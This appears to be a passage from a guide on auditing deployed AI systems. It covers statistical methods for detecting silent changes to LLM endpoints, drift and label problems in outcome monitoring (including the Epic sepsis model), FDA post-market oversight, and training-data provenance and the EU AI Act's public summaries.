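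Facchini's baseline was a third run of GPT-4.1, five weeks after the second. The advantage for elite universities was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.37 in the previous run. But a single repeat is a limited baseline, and other models varied more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

An auditor who tests every hour at the 5% level will get about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by accumulating evidence over time with a method that works like betting. The auditor "bets" that the model has changed and raises an alarm only when the winnings pass a limit set in advance. If the model has not changed, the bets are at fair odds, and an auditor who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of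 ever reaching £20, however long the testing lasts.

One monitor compares batches of 800 short requests. In trials, it detected a new model, a quantized model and two other kinds of change at the next batch. It took 18 batches to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. Keeping the false-alarm rate low can delay detection of small changes.

### Comparing two samples of output

A benchmark needs questions with answers that someone can score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead test whether two sets of text could have come from the same model. They proceed as follows:

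1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model, and the same from the service under test.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same character.
3. Average this count for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the test sample, and pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the samples is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
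4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so the distance would be close to zero.

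In simulations, a version of the test that compared tokens had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.) The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model). All served versions of Llama, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the genuine model as a reference. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave significantly different output from the reference. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

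With a closed model such as GPT-4.1, the auditor has no published weights to compare against, so the reference has to be a sample of outputs that someone saved earlier from the same service. The test can detect only changes made since the sample was saved.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, the rate expected from random alarms. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. A difference from the reference is therefore weak evidence that a company has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

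### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some services return the highest of these probabilities, as logarithms, along with the answer. These probabilities contain much more information than the chosen token alone, because the probability of an answer can fall noticeably while the model still gives that answer.

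In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the candidate tokens. These vary between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and average each token's values. Suppose the averages for three tokens were −0.50, −1.40 and −2.20 last month and are −0.62, −1.36 and −2.34 now. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.14, which average 0.10. Repeatedly shuffling the responses between the two months and recalculating that average, as in model equality testing, shows how often chance would produce a difference at least that large.

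One letter is enough because retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models to compare this method with two others. Their accuracy score is the chance that an altered model looks more different from the original than an unaltered copy does, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

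| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The low cost let the researchers track 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and raised an alarm only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints using this strict rule.

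Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the tracked endpoints seem to have served such models, so a majority was to be expected, but these models also appear to have changed at a higher rate. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly offer closed models, had 3 suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of tracking, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't ensure that the companies hosting it will serve it consistently.

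The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes the strict rule missed.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models, which made the test more expensive there.

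### Using near-ties between tokens

A method from 2026 detects changes using only the tokens a model outputs. At a temperature of zero, a model should always output its most likely token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic make the output switch between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens still appears.

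Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for ties, which are inputs for which two output tokens are about equally likely. They send many very short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then send five of these 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. In each later check, they send the five inputs only three times each. With a perfect tie, an unchanged model would give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so relying on one input would produce too many false alarms. The chance that this happens with all five is about 1 in 1,000.

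In trials that compared nine models with altered versions of each, the method scored 0.90 for accuracy and cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only output text was model equality testing at a temperature of zero, which scored 0.88 and cost $67. The 2025 comparison had probably made equality testing look worse than it is by using less suitable settings.

The researchers found usable ties on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

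### What an alarm proves

An alarm is good evidence that something about the service has changed, if the auditor has a sound baseline and a low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show what changed. When Leshin and colleagues detected a change at a provider called Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the model itself may have stayed the same.

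An auditor also can't tell from an alarm whether users are worse off. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that the distance between two services was only moderately linked to the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. In one case that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues examined, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into text.

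A model's answers can also get worse without a deliberate update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse, on and off, in August and early September 2025. Users complained, but Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A monitor could have raised an alarm sooner, but Anthropic's engineers would still have had to find the cause.

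An alarm therefore gives an auditor of a hiring tool a reason to repeat the fairness test. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) tries to work out in advance which updates would preserve the audited property, so that those updates need no new audit. That requires the auditor to know what kinds of model the owner might switch to, which an outsider rarely does.

### What silence leaves open

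If the test detects no change, the auditor knows only that the model still gives similar answers to the test inputs. Sending the letter "x" can reveal retraining because retraining alters so much of the model, but some changes affect only certain requests. For example, if the provider adds a filter that withholds answers about an applicant's health, the reply to "x" stays the same, but an applicant who mentions a disability may now get a different score.

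An auditor who monitors only OpenAI's model would also miss changes made by the vendor, which could rewrite its instructions to the model or raise the cut-off from 70 to 75. To detect such changes, the auditor has to send inputs through the vendor's product, which may accept only complete applications and return only a score.

Intermittent faults are easy to miss as well. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, Anthropic's bugs affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their worst, so a check of three requests would have missed the fault more than half the time. A provider that wanted to conceal a change could also recognise the monitor's short, unusual prompts and keep answering them as before, although it would risk exposure if other prompts gave different results.

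A lightweight monitor is most useful alongside full fairness tests, which the auditor should run after each alarm and at fixed intervals. Some of the tests should use applications that the provider has not seen.

### What a dated archive allows later

All of these methods need earlier records for comparison, which the auditor can't collect afterwards. *ChatLog* (2023) began saving ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. Daily records let a later auditor date a change to within about a day, while two audits a year apart can show only that it happened sometime between them.

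Saved answers also let others check a finding or apply a different measure to the same answers. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore see that in March, when GPT-4 was asked whether a number was prime, it listed the possible factors and declared the number prime without dividing by any of them. They could have learned this from the archive even if OpenAI had already retired the model.

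The archive has to show which system produced the answers. Facchini had saved the 2025 prompts and could prove that the 2026 prompts matched them byte for byte. But the software had not saved the model name that the provider returns with each response. Billing records supported the identity of three of the four models. For GPT-4.1, the one model that Facchini could test again, OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough, so the only evidence was the program that had sent the requests. An auditor should therefore save the date, the settings, the model name requested and the model name returned with every answer. Publishing a hash of the file on the same day lets others verify that nobody has edited it since.

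An auditor can't use an archive to check for something that the original prompts didn't test. Facchini's 2025 prompts gave each founder a name, pronouns and a university but no age. Providers have since retired two of the models tested, so an outsider can no longer find out whether those two favoured younger founders.

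## Outcome records and falling accuracy in use

Repeated tests can show that a hiring tool has changed, but a tool can become less accurate without changing. Suppose half of a warehouse's applicants have lifting experience, and the tool predicts that they will do the job well and that the others won't. At launch, 80% of the experienced applicants would have done well, compared with 20% of the others, so the tool was right about 80% of applicants. Then the warehouse installs robots, and now only 40% of the experienced applicants would do well, compared with 60% of the others. The tool's predictions stay the same, but it is now right about only 40% of applicants.

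This is concept drift, and it doesn't show up in the applications or the scores. The only direct evidence is outcome labels, the records of how well people did the job.

### The population stability index

Outcome labels take time to collect, so many organisations monitor the inputs or the scores instead. A common statistic for this, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index. It compares how cases were spread across a set of bins, such as ranges of scores, on two dates:

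index = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Score | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |

The index in this example is about 0.06. Analysts usually treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so they would not flag the change, even though the share of high scores has grown by half.

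The index doesn't measure accuracy. When the robots arrive, half of the applicants still have lifting experience, so an index based on experience stays at zero while accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Suppose instead that a nearby supermarket closes and its former cashiers apply, so the share of applicants with lifting experience drops to 20%. The index jumps to 0.42, far above the alarm level. If experience predicts performance as well as before, the tool is still right about 80% of people, and this input drift is harmless.

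A fixed alarm level also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of about (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of bins and N and M are the numbers of cases on the two dates. With ten bins and 100 applicants on each date, the average is 0.18, which would set off the alarm. With 10,000 applicants on each date, the average is only about 0.002, so an index of 0.06 would be strong evidence of a real shift.

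Monitoring inputs can still catch faults early. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In 2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of a common blood test, one of the model's 48 inputs. Laboratories had started using a new test kit that gave different readings, though the patients hadn't changed. Clalit then reran the model for dates up to September 2024, with and without corrected readings, to estimate how the shift affected its predictions.

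A change in a model's output can be harder to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted alerts in early 2020 from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of COVID-19. The model may have become less accurate, but hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, and an auditor couldn't distinguish between these explanations from the counts alone.

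*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for monitoring that tests whether a shift harms performance. It reports that checks after deployment are often manual and sporadic, and that serious harm may occur before clinicians notice a decline.

### Ranking and calibration

Once outcome labels are available, the auditor has to choose a measure of accuracy. Medical studies mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

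The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while the predicted risks become wrong. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* took a model trained on 2016 US survey data to predict severe tooth loss and applied it unchanged to later surveys. By 2024 the AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the ratio of actual to predicted cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were. A clinic that used such a model to offer treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would be treating some people whose real risk was lower. An auditor should ask for calibration figures as well as the AUROC.

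### Labels that arrive late

A lender may need two years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans in January and 100 of the borrowers default within two years, 30 of them in the first six months. An auditor who arrives in July sees a default rate of 3%. This is lower than the 10% rate on older loans because the newer loans have had less time to default, so the difference is not evidence of improvement.

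The auditor can avoid this error by comparing loans at the same age, such as each year's loans six months after approval. But the auditor cannot yet measure any decline in accuracy that affects only later defaults.

### Labels that exist only for approved cases

Some cases never get an outcome label. Suppose a loan model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 default, a rate of 5%. The lender never learns how many of the other 400 would have defaulted.

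In this example, a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. If 40% of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the model was right about 570 approvals and 160 rejections, or 73% of applicants. If only 5% would have defaulted, it was right about 59%, and the people it rejected were no riskier than the people it approved. The lender's records are identical in both cases. Without an assumption about the rejected applicants, the auditor can say only that accuracy lies between 57% and 97%.

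The same gap can hide drift. Perhaps most of the 400 live in a town whose main factory was closed when the lender trained the model. The factory reopens, and the share of these people who would default if given a loan falls from 40% to 5%. The model continues to reject them, the default rate among approved borrowers stays at 5%, and the lender's performance reports show no problem.

The lender could fill the gap by approving a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. Out of 50 such loans, it would expect about 20 defaults in the first case and two or three in the second, which is enough to tell the cases apart. But the lender would have to accept the losses. It could instead check credit records to see whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although people who found another lender may be better risks than people who didn't. An uninvited auditor usually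 can't use either method.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A medical model can appear less accurate because its alerts help doctors prevent the illnesses it predicted. For example, a model might raise alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those illnesses, the records would show that only 20 of the 100 patients fell ill, and the model's precision would appear to have dropped from 40% to 20%.

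Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back:

true precision = observed precision + (share of all patients whose illness the alerts prevented ÷ share of all patients with an alert)

In the example, this is 0.20 + (0.02 ÷ 0.10), or 0.40. The difficulty is estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented. The researchers estimate the number from the change in how often doctors give the treatment and from how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk.

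In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figures were off by about 65% for precision and about 40% for the share of ill patients the model identified. The correction assumes that the analyst has measured everything that affects both who gets treatment and who falls ill, which nobody can verify. It also works only for models that make a single prediction per patient.

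A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding the model's predictions for a random group of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model. They also show that the share of patients without an alert who stay well needs no correction, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Some definitions of sepsis require that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If the model's alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, which is then counted as correct.

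### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known dispute over a medical model's accuracy concerns the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

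Most of the disagreement came from the labels. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. The study did not show that the model had ever performed better at Michigan, so it is not evidence of drift.

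A later Michigan study shows how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays and calculated the model's accuracy from three sets of predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases identified |
|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
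| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The model also used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so some of its apparent success reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Most models would score lower on early predictions because less data is available, but an AUROC of 0.47 still suggests that doctors learned very little from the model that they didn't already know.

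The problem extended beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

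The new version still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to identify 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The test left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their early scores. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

The second version's alerts were live during the study, so they may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated, and therefore which patients counted as having sepsis. That would bias the comparison in favour of the second version. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed since the second version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

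In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. They followed 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals from March to August 2024. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also calculated it weekly and found no drift. This is reassuring, but the study covered less than six months, and with only about 240 sepsis cases a week under the most inclusive definition, a small decline would have been hard to see.

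The mix of patients also affected the AUROC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, few of whom had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. If a hospital stopped scoring the people it sends home, its overall AUROC would probably fall even though the model was no worse for anyone.

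### When accuracy falls for one group

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy falls for one group. Suppose one group makes up 90% of cases and another makes up 10%, and a model is right about 80% of the cases in each. A year later it is right about 81% of the larger group and 71% of the smaller. Overall accuracy is still 80%, because 0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 71% = 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point drop, an auditor needs about 355 labelled cases from the smaller group for each date. The auditor must also know who belongs to that group, and many records don't include this information.

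In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

At the start, the pneumonia model was 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, and a gap opened. The researchers also tested a version recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the overall results. Recalibrating the pneumonia model four times improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. For readmission, accuracy also fell, but the difference between Black and white patients stayed stable.

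Between 2014 and 2023, the pneumonia model's calibration became more similar for men and women, but the gap in accuracy between them grew, so the choice of measure again affected the conclusion. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so an alarm based on overall results mostly reflected how well the model worked for men.

Nobody used these models to treat patients, which avoids the feedback problem but means the study can't show how often deployed products develop such gaps. Davis and colleagues also tested many trends without correcting for their number, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The study is good evidence that one fairness test at launch is not enough, and that retraining a model to restore its overall accuracy may still leave it less accurate for one group.

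### Monitoring medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to Yesil (2026) in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Regulators have had no central way to track how well these devices work once hospitals start using them. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with plans for surveillance after deployment.

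Since 2025 the FDA has mostly asked for comment. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency invited the public to describe practical ways of measuring AI devices' performance in real use and "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift". In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the six topics, one of which was what should trigger a response and what that response should be.

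In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The FDA's announcement (2026) lists monitoring after sale among the topics, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) also lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In December Yesil reported a more concrete step, a contract to build a system for tracking AI devices in use.

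*FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a shift in the FDA's position towards detailed recommendations, including continuous monitoring. But recommendations and requests for comment do not oblige manufacturers to measure accuracy after sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a gradual decline in accuracy may never produce an event that anyone recognises as a malfunction. An auditor therefore can't assume that anyone is checking the accuracy of an authorised device.

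### Which records to request

To judge whether a system still works as well as it did, an auditor should ask the auditee for:

- A version history with the date of every retraining, local adjustment and change of threshold. In the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the score needed to identify 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a product name and version number do not fully describe what a hospital is using.
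- Every prediction, with the time the model made it and the inputs it had at that moment. If the auditee reruns the model on today's records instead, the inputs may include information that arrived later. Without times, an auditor of Epic's first model could have calculated the AUROC of 0.87 but not the 0.47.
- The outcome labels, with their definition, the date of each outcome and the date the auditee learned of it. The auditee should also count the cases without a label and explain why they have none.
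- The alarm thresholds, with the date and reason for each. A threshold chosen after a decline could have been set to excuse it.
- Evidence that alarms led to action, such as investigation notes, a decision to retrain the model or a record of switching it off.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained of too many alerts. The pause is evidence that the hospital could respond to a problem. Because staff complaints prompted it, an auditor should ask for records of such complaints as well as of automatic alarms.

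A log with no alarms could mean that the model is stable or that the monitor doesn't work. To find out which, the auditor can have the auditee run the monitor on old records from a period with a known disruption, such as a change of laboratory kit, and see whether it raises an alarm.

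## Documents about training data

The hiring-tool vendor's third claim is that its training data consists of 200,000 past applications, which client companies supplied with the applicants' consent. To check this, an auditor has to start with the documents the vendor kept while collecting the data and then judge how reliable they are, because selection rates and accuracy figures are irrelevant to this claim.

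### What a provenance file should contain

A provenance file has an entry for each batch of data. For the hiring tool, a batch might be all the applications from one client, and a good entry would look something like this:

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who supplied the data, and how | A logistics firm, from its recruitment database |
| Licence or legal basis | The contract, the uses it allows, and the basis for using personal data | 2019 contract with a clause on model training; applicants' consent forms |
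| Collection dates | When people created the records, and when the developer received them | Applications from 2016 to 2018, received in March 2019 |
| Filtering | Each rule, and how many records it removed | 6,200 received, minus 700 duplicates and 500 incomplete forms |
| Labelling | Who assigned the labels, and on what instructions | "Hired" or "rejected", from the managers' own decisions |
| Personal data | What the records contain, and what the developer did with it | Names and addresses deleted, work history kept |
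| Versions | A hash for each version, and the models trained on it | Version 3, used for the March retraining |
| Deletions | Each request, and the developer's response | 14 people withdrew consent in 2021; absent from version 4 |

An auditor can check some of this with simple arithmetic. The firm sent 6,200 applications and the vendor removed 1,200, so version 3 should contain 5,000 from this client. If it contains 5,400, at least one entry is wrong.

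Deleting an application from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. Unless the file lists which version of the dataset each model used, nobody can tell whether the applications of the 14 people who withdrew their consent still influence the tool's scores.

### From a web page to a model

Developers of language models take much of their text from the web, usually without a contract. Many use Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and releases them in dated snapshots. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article in 2022:

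1. Common Crawl copies the article. The snapshot contains the article's address and the time of copying, but no licence from the newspaper.
2. A developer downloads the snapshot. For outsiders the trail often ends here, because the developer doesn't say which snapshot it used, and different snapshots contain different pages.
3. The developer extracts the text, filters it and removes duplicates. If three sites carried the article, the surviving copy may come from one that had no right to publish it. If the software saves only the text, the address is lost too.
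4. The developer mixes the text with other data and trains a model, perhaps on only part of the mixture. Without a log of the training run, nobody can say whether the model saw the article.
5. In 2024 the newspaper asks for the article's removal. Common Crawl may agree, but the developer's copy stays where it is unless the developer deletes it as well.

Published documents show some of these breaks. According to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version. They also rarely explain what they do when a public dataset goes offline after a copyright complaint.

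A missing record of training data can decide a legal argument. In a Hungarian case, the press publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained Gemini on those articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical. A list of the sites in Gemini's training data might have shown whether the articles were used.

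### Wrong licences, datasheets and model cards

Even when a dataset has a licence, it may be the wrong one. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. In a larger study of text, speech and video datasets at the end of 2024, the group found that fewer than a third of datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source material in widely used datasets was barred from commercial use. The people who compile a dataset can attach a permissive licence to material they don't own.

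Permissions also change. In another 2024 study, the group found that in one year websites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a popular dataset made from Common Crawl, and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A crawl that complied with every site's restrictions in 2022 might not have complied in 2024, so the file needs collection dates. These figures are at least two years old and hosting sites may have improved, but an auditor should still look up the terms of the original material rather than rely on the label on the download page.

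Datasheets and model cards were early attempts to standardise this information. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset answer a fixed set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and who maintains it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, describe a trained model's intended uses, its accuracy for different groups and, usually briefly, its training data.

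Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and many developers skip them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the hosting site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose model (one that suits many tasks, such as GPT or Gemini) in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market by then. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

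The form has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the rough size of the data. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (text or images that another AI model generated). In the third, the provider explains how it respected website owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the provider must publish the summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model by the day of release. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that open-source models are not exempt and that providers who continue training must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model describes only the data it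 added. If the original model is old enough that its summary is not due until 2027, most of the training data may not yet appear in any summary.

The form allows very broad answers. For text, the middle of its three size bands runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in that band could be 10,000 times the size of another. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission's AI Office for choosing such ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed. Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, argues that a single summary can reveal little by design, and that any value comes from comparing several.

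A list of crawled websites would be the most useful disclosure for a newspaper or a photographer. Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of domain names, though MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the requirement's scope.

### The first five summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the form into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. An evaluator awards 1, 0.5 or 0 for each check and weights the result by importance. The checks produce a transparency score, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which combines how easy the information is to find and to understand.

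By 12 January 2026 their search had turned up five documents to score:

| Model (provider) | Transparency | Usefulness | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant detail |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Public datasets described only in outside papers |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company, no version number |
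| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Whole sections missing, including user data |

The Phi-4 file resembled the form but did not mention the law, so Microsoft may not have meant it as a summary. Where the form has a yes-or-no question about the use of data, the file has a sentence saying that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

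Bria got 100% for transparency in all six sections about data, largely because it says it trained only on licensed material, and the form requires little detail about such material. The hiring-tool vendor makes the same kind of claim, which is the kind that most needs checking against contracts. The scoring was not very independent, because one person scored each summary and then went through the scores with a second person. The lack of recorded disagreements is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

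The search found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. A month earlier, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models came with only brief descriptions of their data. Small organisations had filled in the form, so the large companies could almost certainly have done so too.

### What changed after August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the requirement until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

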